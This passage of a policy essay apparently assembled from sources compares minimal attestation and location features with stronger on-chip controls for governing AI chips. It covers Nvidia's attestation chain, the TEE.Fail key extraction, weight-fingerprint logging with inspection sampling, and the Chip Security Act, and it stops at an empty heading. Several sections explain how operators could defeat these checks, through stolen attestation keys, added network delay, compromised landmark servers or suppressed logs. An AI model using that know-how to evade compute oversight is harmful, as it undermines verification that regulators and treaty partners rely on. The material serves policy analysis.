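# Minimal Attestation Features or Ambitious On-Chip Controls as the First Step in Governing AI Chips

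## The two starting points and what a flawed first version could cost

On-chip governance means using features of an AI chip, its firmware or its board to report on or restrict how the operator uses the chip. These chips are specialized processors, mostly designed by Nvidia, that data centers connect by the thousand to train and run AI models. Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip, and the manufacturer can usually update it after sale.

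Two policy aims motivate the governance of AI chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and officials want to know where exported chips end up. In the longer term, states that agreed to limit AI development would need a way to check one another's compliance. In both cases, the operator is whoever runs the chips, and the verifier is the regulator, treaty partner or other party that checks the operator's claims.

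Some researchers would start with a minimal feature that supports one limited claim, such as that a chip is in Singapore, or applies one simple rule. Others would start with hardware that enforces workload limits, which restrict what or how much a chip may compute. The first version of either will probably have flaws, so it matters which start would leave people more willing to rely on chip-based verification once a flaw becomes known. Legislators now face a version of this choice. In November 2026, a bill requiring location checks was a candidate for inclusion in the Senate's annual defense act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

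### Why chips are a target

The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes current techniques for reading a model's inner workings as inadequate for proving anything reliable to another party, and names computing power as one of the most promising things to verify instead. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons for focusing on computing power. Large training runs draw so much power in physical buildings that outsiders can detect them. Sellers can withhold chips from a buyer, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. And computing can be measured by counting the arithmetic operations a chip performs.

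The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but Ansari finds that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on figures that developers report themselves.

Chips also come from very few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines. A requirement placed on a handful of firms would therefore reach nearly every new AI chip. It would leave most other electronics alone, since high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to a figure cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). But a mistake would spread just as widely.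 Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and a fault in one popular design could affect a large share of them.

Counting computation has limits that no chip feature can fix. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with fewer operations, and they are learning to spread training across distant sites. Ansari treats both trends as threats to any rule based on a computing threshold, even if the count is accurate.

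### Roots of trust, secure boot and attestation

Most of the proposals use the same few security components. One is the root of trust, a small part of the chip that holds a secret key set at manufacture and supports the chip's other security checks. *Roots of Trust* (2016), from the US standards agency NIST, stresses that roots of trust must be secure by design because all other safeguards depend on them without checking them. Designers often put them in hardware, where malicious software cannot alter them.

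Secure boot is the first check built on that foundation. When the chip starts, it checks the cryptographic signature on its firmware and runs only if the signature comes from an approved source. This prevents an operator from swapping in firmware that skips a rule.

Attestation reports the result to an outside party through a signed statement from the device about its identity and the firmware or software it is running. O'Gara and colleagues describe the usual steps. The device keeps a private key and shares the matching public key. It measures its own state, signs the measurements with the private key and sends them. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the statement came from that device and wasn't changed on the way. The internet standard for the procedure, RFC Editor's *RFC 9334*, separates appraising the evidence from deciding whether to trust the device, and different organizations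 may do each. Some processors also contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that hides code and data from the machine's operator and can attest to what it runs.

A valid signature shows only which device produced a number. If someone has tampered with the meter behind that number, the device will still sign the wrong figure. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that commercial chips already have much of the needed functionality, but that manufacturers do not usually design it to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Under on-chip governance, that attacker may be the chip's owner, who in ordinary cloud computing wants the security to work.

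### From reporting to enforcement

The mechanisms fall on a scale according to what the chip itself does.

| Mechanism | Claim or rule | What the chip does when something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signed identity | This is a particular chip, running particular firmware | Nothing; the verifier notices a bad or missing signature |
| Usage log | The chip has done a certain amount of computing | Nothing; the verifier compares the log with the operator's declaration |
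| Location check | The chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Nothing; the verifier investigates |
| Offline license | The chip may do a set amount of computing before renewal | Stops, or runs at reduced capacity |
| Workload limit | The chip may not exceed a cap, for example on operations or on connected chips | Refuses or halts the work |

A signed identity does not show what the operator is doing with the chip. A usage log adds a quantity, such as hours or clock cycles, and needs counters that the operator cannot reset and that keep their value when the power goes off. A location check times a chip's reply to a server at a known place, which limits how far away the chip can be because a signal can travel only so far in that time. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, count location checks among the measures that regulators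 could put in place within about a year, since they rely on attestation features that chips already have. They also say that such checks detect violations but do not enforce anything, so somebody still has to follow up.

The offline license is hard to classify as either minimal or ambitious. It is a signed permission that the chip checks without a network connection, and it allows a set amount of computing before it must be renewed. The issuer need not learn anything about the operator's work. The license is minimal in design, but unlike a log, it can stop a data center.

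Workload limits require the most from the hardware. A cap on cluster size, for instance, requires each chip to authenticate the chips it exchanges data with and to refuse any beyond the permitted number. A more elaborate design is the guarantee processor, a second processor sealed in with the AI chip that monitors its work and enforces agreed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes using it for international agreements. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing thousands of security blocks throughout the AI chip itself, each of which checks for a current authorization.

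The more ambitious mechanisms are less ready. Ansari rated 20 on-chip and off-chip governance mechanisms and classed software-based location checks as near-term, while on-chip metering and hardware off-switches still need research and development. The mechanisms that a treaty would most need were the least mature. This is a strong reason to begin with reporting for anyone who wants results soon. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), takes a cautious form of that view. It finds location verification feasible but seriously limited, and recommends that companies try out different methods for a period before regulators mandate any of them.

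Those who would start with stronger hardware can argue that waiting also carries risks. O'Gara and colleagues observe that every month adds to the stock of chips with no governance features. The concentrated supply chain that makes a mandate practical may not last, either. Ansari adds that overselling weak mechanisms could create a "false sense of security" and so delay better ones. As a compromise, CNAS suggests installing strong features early and leaving them unused until they are needed. That would allow more time, but operators would have to trust a promise that the controls would stay dormant until then.

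### How fast each layer can change after a mistake

How long a flaw takes to fix depends on which layer of the hardware contains it. According to 2026 estimates based on experience and conversations with semiconductor companies, a firmware change takes a few weeks at best and realistically one to two months. Engineers can make one at almost any point in production. Some changes to the board, the circuit card that holds the chip, take a few months, such as adding a small monitoring processor. Others, such as a new memory layout, depend on scarce parts and could take longer. A change to the die, the piece of silicon itself, takes more than two years, so a die-level feature ordered from Nvidia in early 2026 could first ship in 2028, with the company's Feynman generation.

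These rough figures measure the time to a corrected product, and replacing the chips already in use takes longer. Ansari, drawing on the CNAS work, estimates that full on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Firmware has a great advantage because an update can reach chips that customers already own. But an operator who profits from a flaw has a strong reason to keep the old version. CNAS proposes a security module that would block any chip without current firmware, which would solve that problem but give considerable power to whoever signs the updates.

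A minimal feature can be harder to repair than an ambitious one. The maker of a firmware license can patch it in weeks. A signed identity looks far more modest, but it depends on a key that the factory fixed in the silicon. If an attacker copies that key onto other hardware, every claim signed with it becomes doubtful, including claims about location. Cryptographic methods built into hardware are also hard to repair. Ansari notes that when one becomes obsolete, the remedy is new hardware. A designer can therefore be right about what a feature should attest to and still have no easy way to correct an error, because that depends on where the feature sits in the machine.

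### Credibility and the four failures

Credibility here means that verifiers, operators and chip buyers are willing to rely on a mechanism and its successors, though these groups want different things from it.

A verifier needs to be able to trust a clean report, and how much trust is needed depends on the use. Avellar and Grunewald argue that an export check can be worth having even if some people evade it, provided that evasion becomes more expensive. A treaty partner worried about a secret military program would want much stronger assurance. Operators care about confidentiality and uninterrupted work, and they have to explain themselves when a check goes wrong. They are often the same companies that bought the chips, and buyers can decline to purchase. A government buying chips from abroad also has to consider its dependence on the country that makes them.

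Four kinds of failure damage these relationships, and lumping them together as "the mechanism broke" hides most of what matters.

A flawed first version could miss violations. An operator could move a chip or exceed a limit while the verifier still receives a normal report. This mainly hurts the verifier, and it can go on for years because a check that misses violations produces the same reports as one that has none to find.

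A flawed system can produce **false accusations**, in which an honest operator appears to have broken a rule. This can easily happen with location checks, because a slow reply leaves a chip's position uncertain. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden place whenever the measurements cannot rule it out. That policy would catch more smugglers, but it would also put operators with congested networks under suspicion. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues more broadly that law-abiding firms would spend money on unproven systems and on reporting false positives while practiced smugglers carried on.

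**Wrongful shutdown** occurs when a chip stops or loses capacity although its operator has done nothing wrong. A license might fail to renew, or a tamper sensor might misfire. Even rare errors add up in a large cluster. If each chip's sensor gives a false alarm once every ten years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips will have about 27 false alarms a day. If a chip responds to an alarm by erasing keys or burning out fuses, some of the damage will be permanent. A feature that only reports cannot cause a wrongful shutdown by itself, but it can if a government attaches a shutdown rule to its reports.

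**Abuse by the controller** occurs when whoever receives the data or issues the permissions uses that position for something else, such as surveillance or political pressure. This can happen even when the technology works as designed. Ansari considers remote disablement politically speculative for this reason, since many states would refuse to let another country control it. O'Gara and colleagues add that an agency with this power would attract attackers even if its own staff behaved well. Some proposals would divide the power. CSET would have a certified third party run the servers for location checks, and other designs require several governments to approve a change before chips accept it.

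People affected by a wrongful shutdown notice within minutes and complain loudly, but a missed violation may surface only if an outside researcher or investigator happens to find it. The public record of failures is therefore a poor guide to which mechanisms are weakest. An ambitious control could quickly lose its operators' trust over a fault that engineers fix in a month, while a reporting feature stays trusted because its failures go unnoticed.

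### Five questions for comparing cases

Proposals, laws and shipped products differ too much for a single score, but the same questions apply to all of them.

1. What did the feature claim? A break in something that promised only to identify a chip is a smaller event than the same break in something that promised to stop forbidden work.
2. What went wrong, or could? The answer may be one of the four failures or several at once, and for an unbuilt proposal it can only be a forecast.
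3. How would it come to light? Some flaws announce themselves, and others wait for an inspection, a leak or a researcher with time to spare.
4. What could be repaired without replacing chips? This depends on the layer at fault and on whether operators would install the repair.
5. What happened to trust in it and its successors? The best evidence is conduct: whether verifiers kept accepting the reports, whether operators left the feature switched on, and whether customers bought the next version.

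## Signed identity and usage logs on data-center AI chips

Signed identity is the minimal feature closest to everyday use. Nvidia has offered it as part of confidential computing on its data-center chips since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. A hospital renting a chip from a cloud company can use it to check that the chip is genuine and that the company's staff cannot read patient data. A regulator could run the same check on a chip whose owner may want to cheat.

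### How an Nvidia chip identifies itself

Nvidia has published only an outline of the process. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of the rest for the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by monitoring the exchanges between the chip and its software and reading Nvidia's patents. The scheme resembles the older Trusted Platform Module in personal computers.

1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip, where only a dedicated security processor can read it. Nvidia also signs a certificate vouching that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
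2. Whenever the chip starts, it checks its firmware in stages. Permanent code runs first and checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware, which checks the piece after that. Some boards carry a separate security controller that also checks the earliest firmware.
3. The chip measures what it has loaded. A measurement is a hash, a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. The chip mixes its factory secret with some of these measurements to derive a second key, the attestation key.
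4. A verifier collects the chip's certificates and follows them in a chain of five, from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so that a tampered driver cannot substitute another. It also asks Nvidia's servers whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
5. The verifier then requests the report itself. The chip returns 64 measurement records and the version numbers of its firmware and driver, all signed with the attestation key. The verifier downloads Nvidia's list of expected measurements and compares them one by one.

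If everything matches, the customer can release secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model, to the protected machine. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, this handshake typically happens once, at startup. In Nvidia's tests on its HGX B300 hardware, the protected mode reduced throughput by 1% to 7.5%, a loss most operators could probably accept.

The arrangement depends on Nvidia, which signs the certificates, publishes the expected measurements and reports whether certificates have been revoked. Intel's verification service can examine the chip's evidence locally, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. A government that distrusts Nvidia or the United States would therefore gain little by running the check on its own computers.

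### What a passed check leaves open

A passed check is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia chip took part and that it started with Nvidia-approved firmware. It does not show who is using the chip, where the chip is or what it is computing. A verifier also needs a register of owners, a location check and some record of the work to establish those facts.

Attestation can get part of the way to the last of these, because the processor that hosts the AI chip can also measure the customer's software. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Gloria Z (2026) examined how much this would help a treaty inspector. She found that attesting to one deployment falls far short of accounting for a whole machine, because an operator could show the inspector a compliant deployment and start a second one that nobody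 monitors. By her rough calculation, diverting 1% of the capacity of a data center with 10,000 chips would be enough to reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty the institute has proposed, in about 100 days.

The measurements describe what the machine loaded at launch, so someone who compromises the operating system later can change what the machine does without changing the measurements. A verifier could request reports more often, but they would not reveal the change if they only repeated the launch measurements.

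A rival government may also doubt the chip's reports. Gloria Z notes that whoever can certify keys in Nvidia's name could produce valid reports for chips that do not exist. The hardware is also hard for outsiders to inspect. Gu and colleagues found 1,042 control registers on the H100 that still returned data to the host machine in protected mode, and Nvidia has not documented what they do. They also found some control information crossing between processor and chip without protection, and reported their findings to Nvidia. None of this proves that the attestation is unsound, but a rival government would be relying on a design it cannot fully inspect.

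### From one chip to a rack

Developers train the largest models on very large clusters, and O'Gara and colleagues give an example of more than 100,000 H100s. Attestation began at a much smaller scale, since a protected virtual machine in Nvidia's first releases could use only one H100. Nvidia later added a mode for eight Hopper chips and the four switches that connect them. This mode also attests the switches, but Nvidia left traffic between the chips unencrypted for speed.

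The next generation, Blackwell, has encryption hardware in the links between chips. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) described a mode with encrypted links for up to eight chips, but customers had to wait for software that supported it. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, one user could not get the links to appear on an eight-chip machine and later confirmed that they worked with a newer driver.

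Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a full rack of 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. VentureBeat called it the first platform to do so, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reported that it had gone into production. This is fast progress for a feature that was in early access in 2023. Still, a training run on 100,000 chips would occupy about 1,400 such racks, and valid reports from all of them would not by themselves show that the racks had worked on the same model.

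### Breaks by researchers with physical access

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix disclosed an attack called TEE.Fail. With physical access to a server, they extracted secret keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the two trusted execution environments that Nvidia's confidential computing relies on. The Hacker News (2025) reported that these included attestation keys from fully updated machines with trusted status. Those keys also allowed the researchers to defeat Nvidia's scheme and run AI workloads without any protection. Two related attacks disclosed weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, affected servers with an older type of memory, but SecurityWeek noted that TEE.Fail works on Intel's and AMD's latest products.

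Intel and AMD both published advisories, but according to SC Media, neither company intended to issue a mitigation. In Nvidia's earlier white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks" as threats the product should withstand and "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. The researchers used cheap equipment, so it is unclear whether their attack counts as basic or sophisticated.

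Gu and colleagues list published software flaws in the Intel and AMD environments from 2022 to 2026 and say that these call for firmware and microcode updates, but no such update was available for TEE.Fail. A vendor that learns of a stolen key can revoke the key's certificate, but an attacker could then take a key from another machine of the same design. A lasting fix would probably require redesigned processors.

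Until then, a verifier must consider who has physical access to the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that discussions of the subject conflate three things: encryption that hides the work, proof of what software is running, and a verifiable statement about physical custody. A hospital can rely on the cloud company's locked and guarded building for the third, but a regulator cannot, because the operator it suspects controls the building.

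The reports describe keys taken from Intel and AMD processors, not the key that Nvidia burns into its own chips, so the break mattered little to a verifier who used Nvidia's signature only to establish that a genuine chip existed. But a verifier who used the combined evidence to establish that a particular workload had run under protection could no longer rely on that evidence for any affected machine in an adversary's possession.

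TEE.Fail does not seem to have put off commercial buyers. Tech Edition names eleven cloud providers that are adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and IBM Cloud. This is evidence that a product can keep its customers after a serious and unrepaired flaw. But those customers mostly worry about a curious administrator or a hacker who gets in over the network, and TEE.Fail did not make either more dangerous, so their continued trust is a poor guide to how treaty partners would have reacted.

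### Fingerprints of model weights

Attestation describes the state of a machine, but a regulator who wants to limit training needs to know what work the machine has done. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a log of that work. The title uses Chinchilla, a large language model from DeepMind, to stand for any training run big enough to regulate.

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds some of the weights. Under the proposal, the firmware would briefly pause the chip at random moments, so that the operator could not know when to swap in harmless weights. During each pause, the firmware would copy the chip's weights to the operator's own storage and compute a hash of them, which serves as a fingerprint. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but only the original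 weights will match it. The chip would keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to.

Inspectors would pick chips at random from a register of owners and visit them or have them shipped to a neutral site. They would confirm the serial number, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. The operator would have to keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

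The analysis would happen elsewhere, on a small computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The operator would load the transcript onto the cluster, which would retrain a few short segments, confirm that the results are close to the recorded weights, and check that the run could have produced the fingerprint. The cluster would then test whether the run obeyed the rules. The inspectors would see the result of that test but not the data or the model.

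This last stage is the least developed. Researchers have already defeated published methods for proving that a transcript is genuine, and Shavit leaves a secure and efficient method to future work. He also sees no straightforward way for a chip to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so some chips would need an exemption. Some older chips also lack the security features needed to take part.

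Shavit anticipated the problem that TEE.Fail later demonstrated. He assumes that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, and he relies on physical inspections to catch this, since most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide. Inspections provide some of the evidence about custody that a remote report lacks, but they would miss an attack that left the chip unmarked.

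### How many chips to inspect

Checking only a sample of chips makes the scheme affordable. Suppose that 1% of an operator's chips took part in an undeclared run and that inspectors check 300 chips at random. The chance that none of the 300 took part is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that did.

The chance of catching an undeclared run depends much more on the share of chips involved than on the size of the fleet. Three hundred checks work about as well on a million chips as on 20,000, provided that the share is the same. If only 0.1% of the chips took part, 300 checks would catch the run about 26% of the time, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%.

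A chip that took part might also have recorded nothing, since the snapshots are random. Shavit's formula allows for this. In a simplified form, the number of chips to inspect is

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−fT)))

where p is the desired chance of detection, q the share of chips in the run, f the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and T the length of the run in days. With one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day run, about 95% of the participating chips will have recorded at least one. The inspectors then need 314 chips for a 95% chance of detection, where perfect recording would need 299.

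Shavit estimated that to catch any run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days, with 90% probability, inspectors would have to check roughly 232,000 chips a year out of ten million worldwide. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of checks grows in proportion to the number of chips, so the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite would require about 470 inspectors on the same assumptions.

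These figures assume that the logs are accurate and the chip register is complete. If a firmware flaw let the operator suppress the log on nine out of ten participating chips, the 1% in the example would shrink to 0.1% and the chance of detection would fall from 95% to 26%. If the flaw worked on every chip, the chance would be zero no matter how many chips the inspectors opened, unless they noticed the tampering.

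The same arithmetic can work against an honest operator. If ordinary faults corrupted the logs of one chip in a thousand, an inspection of 300 chips would find at least one suspicious log about 26% of the time. The operator could use Shavit's transcripts to respond, but a first version would need a procedure for such cases before the first inspection, and some tolerance for innocent errors.

### Reusing performance counters

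A cheaper way to record usage is already built into the hardware. According to RAND research that Ansari cites, the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power consumption. Engineers use them to find out why a program runs slowly. A regulator could collect the totals and compare them with what the operator declared.

Ansari considers this the least expensive route to metering but the weakest against an adversary, because firmware can access the counters and they were not designed to resist tampering. He would use them for domestic regulation, where cloud companies mostly cooperate.

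The counters also conflict with attestation. Detailed counts can reveal what a program is doing, and Gloria Z cites attacks that used them to recover secrets from protected machines. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia therefore switches the counters off in its full confidential mode and leaves them on only in a developer mode. A regulator therefore could not get both a signed report of full protection and a count of operations from one of these chips. A single total released once a day would presumably leak much less than a live feed, but Nvidia would have to build that feature.

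Even an accurate counter shows less than a fingerprint. It can show only how many operations a chip performed in a month, so an operator could overstate the size of a legal job, use the difference for a secret one, and still report a total that matches the counter. A fingerprint taken during the secret job would expose it, because the fingerprint would match no declared transcript. But a counter works without transcripts or a trusted cluster and doesn't depend on solving an open research problem, and a regulator could start collecting totals from cooperative companies fairly soon.

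### What a flaw would spoil

Identity reports and usage logs both produce evidence that people will rely on for years. A flaw can damage existing records, future records, or the chip's operation.

| Flaw | Past evidence | Future evidence | The chip's operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies one chip's factory key | Doubtful back to the earliest possible date of the theft | Worthless for that chip | Continues |
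| A thief copies Nvidia's certifying key | Doubtful for every chip that depends on it | Worthless until Nvidia replaces the certificates | Continues, but customers may withhold confidential work |
| The operator can skip log entries | Has gaps that nobody can fill | Sound again once chips run corrected firmware | Continues |
| The operator can reset a counter | Totals are unreliable | Sound again once the makers close the gap | Continues |
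| The operator can fake a transcript | Usable again with better tests | Sound again with better tests | Continues |

Stolen keys do the most lasting damage. TEE.Fail worked on fully updated machines, so someone else may have secretly used the same attack earlier. Old reports from machines in an opponent's hands may still be true, but a verifier can no longer be sure of them. The verifier can limit this damage by putting a fresh random number in each request and recording when the answer arrives, so that a thief cannot use a stolen key to backdate a forged answer.

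Nvidia's design also limits the damage from some leaks. The chip derives its attestation key partly from its firmware, so a firmware update that fixes a bug can also replace an attestation key the bug exposed. No update will help if an attacker gets the factory secret from which the key is also derived.

Faults in how a chip records its logs are harder to fix later than faults in how inspectors analyze them. A snapshot that the chip never took cannot be recovered. But if the fingerprints are sound and only the tests of the transcripts are weak, inspectors can later run better tests against the same fingerprints, provided that the operator still has the transcripts. Shavit thinks this favors the inspectors, because operators must commit to their transcripts without knowing which tests they will face. This is a good reason to put a simple recorder on the chip and do the complicated analysis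 somewhere that engineers can change it. The drawback is the cost of storage, since each intermediate version of a large model may take up terabytes.

Shavit also argues for an early start because security features "often require multiple iterations to get right". A reporting feature suits this process because engineers can fix the feature while the chips keep working. The argument holds only if someone is looking for faults. Outside researchers found TEE.Fail in products that companies had already bought and anyone could test. A logging system that only its maker and a regulator could examine might go through several versions without anyone discovering the flaws in the first.

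A reporting feature can sometimes stop a chip from working. Under confidential computing, the customer's software waits for a valid report before it releases any keys, so a mistaken revocation would keep that customer's work from starting. In one version of Shavit's log, the chip sends its fingerprints to a central server instead of storing them, and must wait for the server to acknowledge them before resuming work. Although this log is not meant to be an off switch, a server failure would idle every chip waiting for an acknowledgment.

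## Location checks and the US Chip Security Act

A location check requires less of a chip than a usage log. The chip signs a short message and returns it quickly, and a server elsewhere does the rest. Location checks are also the minimal feature closest to becoming a legal requirement in the United States, mainly because of smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

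### How the check works

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares several ways of locating a chip. It advises against relying on GPS, because satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data center and are cheap to fake. Internet addresses and nearby cell towers are also unreliable against a skilled opponent. The paper recommends timing the chip's replies, a method known as a delay-based check.

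1. The verifier sets up landmark servers, which are ordinary computers at known places.
2. A server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, to make sure that the right chip answered.
5. The server halves the round-trip time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
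6. If several servers do this, each result gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where the circles overlap.

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal takes about 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 km from the server. An operator might have a faster route, such as a radio link, but no signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. The chip therefore can't be more than 5 × 300 = 1,500 km away.

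Both figures are upper limits. The chip could also be in the building next door, on a slow network.

Whether 1,500 km is precise enough depends on where the server is. Mainland China is more than 1,500 km from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore shows that the chip is not in mainland China, even at the higher signal speed. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Seoul does not show this, because the Chinese port of Qingdao is only about 600 km away. To rule out Qingdao, the Seoul server would need a reply in under 6 milliseconds at fiber speed, or under 4 at vacuum speed. IAPS therefore suggests several servers for each continent or region far from China and Russia, but one for each major city or subregion in East Asia and Eastern Europe.

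### Slow replies and false ones

Data travels more slowly over real networks than in the formula, because it takes indirect routes and waits in queues. In an example from IAPS, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds. By the fiber figure, that delay places the chip within 35,600 km of the server. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the chip could be anywhere on Earth.

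A regulator has to decide how to treat such replies and which speed to use in the formula. Using the fiber speed lets more honest operators' chips pass, but someone with a faster connection could make a chip seem closer than it is. The vacuum speed rules this out because no signal can exceed it. However, after some trials with real servers, IAPS thought that honest operators' chips might fail this stricter test more than half the time. Repeating the check and keeping the fastest reply would help, since congestion only adds time, but a chip with a permanently indirect connection would still look suspicious.

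Even a low false alarm rate would create a lot of work. Suppose a regulator checks 100,000 chips, 100 of which have been smuggled, and all the smuggled chips and 1% of the others fail. Investigators would have about 1,100 failures to follow up, and only one in eleven would be a smuggled chip. In practice the failures would cluster, because one poor connection affects a whole data center. Investigators would then have fewer sites to visit, but an honest company could have all its chips come under suspicion.

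Dishonest operators can also interfere with the timing by adding delay, which blurs or shifts a chip's estimated location. IAPS cites an experiment in which researchers moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping notice. Delay doesn't help an operator when the verifier only wants to rule out a forbidden country, because it makes the chip fail the check. IAPS thought this narrower check, which is considerably harder to fake, was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. Determining a chip's actual location still had unresolved problems.

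An attacker can also defeat the narrower check by taking over landmark servers and reporting false times, or by copying a chip's attestation key and answering for the chip from anywhere. IAPS expects sophisticated opponents to get past the check sometimes and compares it to a spam filter. For treaty verification, the paper calls for provably secure mechanisms.

Most of these faults are fairly easy to repair, the main exception being the key. The timing limits, the number of servers and the rules for slow replies are outside the chip, so a verifier can change them without modifying any hardware.

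### What a location leaves out

CSET puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so a check cannot reliably tell neighboring data centers apart. This hardly matters for export controls except near a border, since the question is usually which country a chip is in.

More importantly, a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running regional cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Customers can rent chips over the internet without smuggling them. The US Commerce Department addressed remote access separately with rules in November 2026. Companies now need a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand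 or Brazil (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

A location check also cannot find a chip that is switched off, because the chip does not respond to the server. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. A verifier with a complete register would see which chips had not responded, but chips also fail to respond when they break, await installation or run in a data center with no outside connection.

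Engineers have proposed other methods that cover some of these gaps but open others. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a scheme in which neighboring machines keep confirming one another's presence, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group. The scheme shows that the machines have stayed together, but not where they are.

### A bill in stages

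Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes it as a bipartisan response to the gray market in chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* revised an earlier text but kept its staged design.

| Stage | What the 2025 text provides | Deadline |
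|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Exported AI chips need a mechanism that verifies their location | Originally 180 days after enactment; one year in the July draft |
| Study | Commerce assesses what to add, with tamper prevention and workload verification among the subjects | Report to Congress within one year of enactment |
| Further requirements | Commerce requires the additional mechanisms it has judged appropriate, if any | Within two years of completing the study |

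Location verification is a minimal feature, but the study covers much more. It includes workload verification, which means checking what a chip computes and is a step toward limiting workloads. The 2025 text also lists ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips, which comes close to remote disabling. A buyer reading the bill could reasonably see the location check as the start of broader controls, although Commerce might conclude that no further controls are needed.

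The July draft was less strict with industry than the text it revised. It allowed methods other than a ping, including on-site audits and certification by an American company that controls the chips. Customers who accepted the check could also benefit, because the draft suggested incentives such as faster license processing for products with enhanced security and provided for recommendations to loosen export rules for chips with approved mechanisms.

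Two provisions affect the risks of false accusations and of abuse by the controller. Export license holders would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The draft does not define credible information, so it is unclear whether a few slow replies would count. Commerce could also keep a record of every covered chip sold abroad, with its location and current user. This record would make the checks much more useful, as IAPS argues, but it would also show the US government where other countries' AI hardware is.

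The draft includes a clause on kill switches meant to reassure buyers. Under this clause, nothing in the act should "be construed as directing" Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause also covers mechanisms that would weaken a chip's cybersecurity, and another clause covers hardware-based location checks.

CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to critics from an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes the clause on kill switches and describes it as an explicit prohibition, which overstates it somewhat. The clause prevents anyone from reading the act as an order to install a kill switch. It does not forbid Commerce to seek one under another authority or a company to build one, and a future Congress could repeal it. Still, the clause gives buyers a public text to cite if the government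 changes course, which is more than a chipmaker's private assurance would give them.

### From the committee text to the defense act

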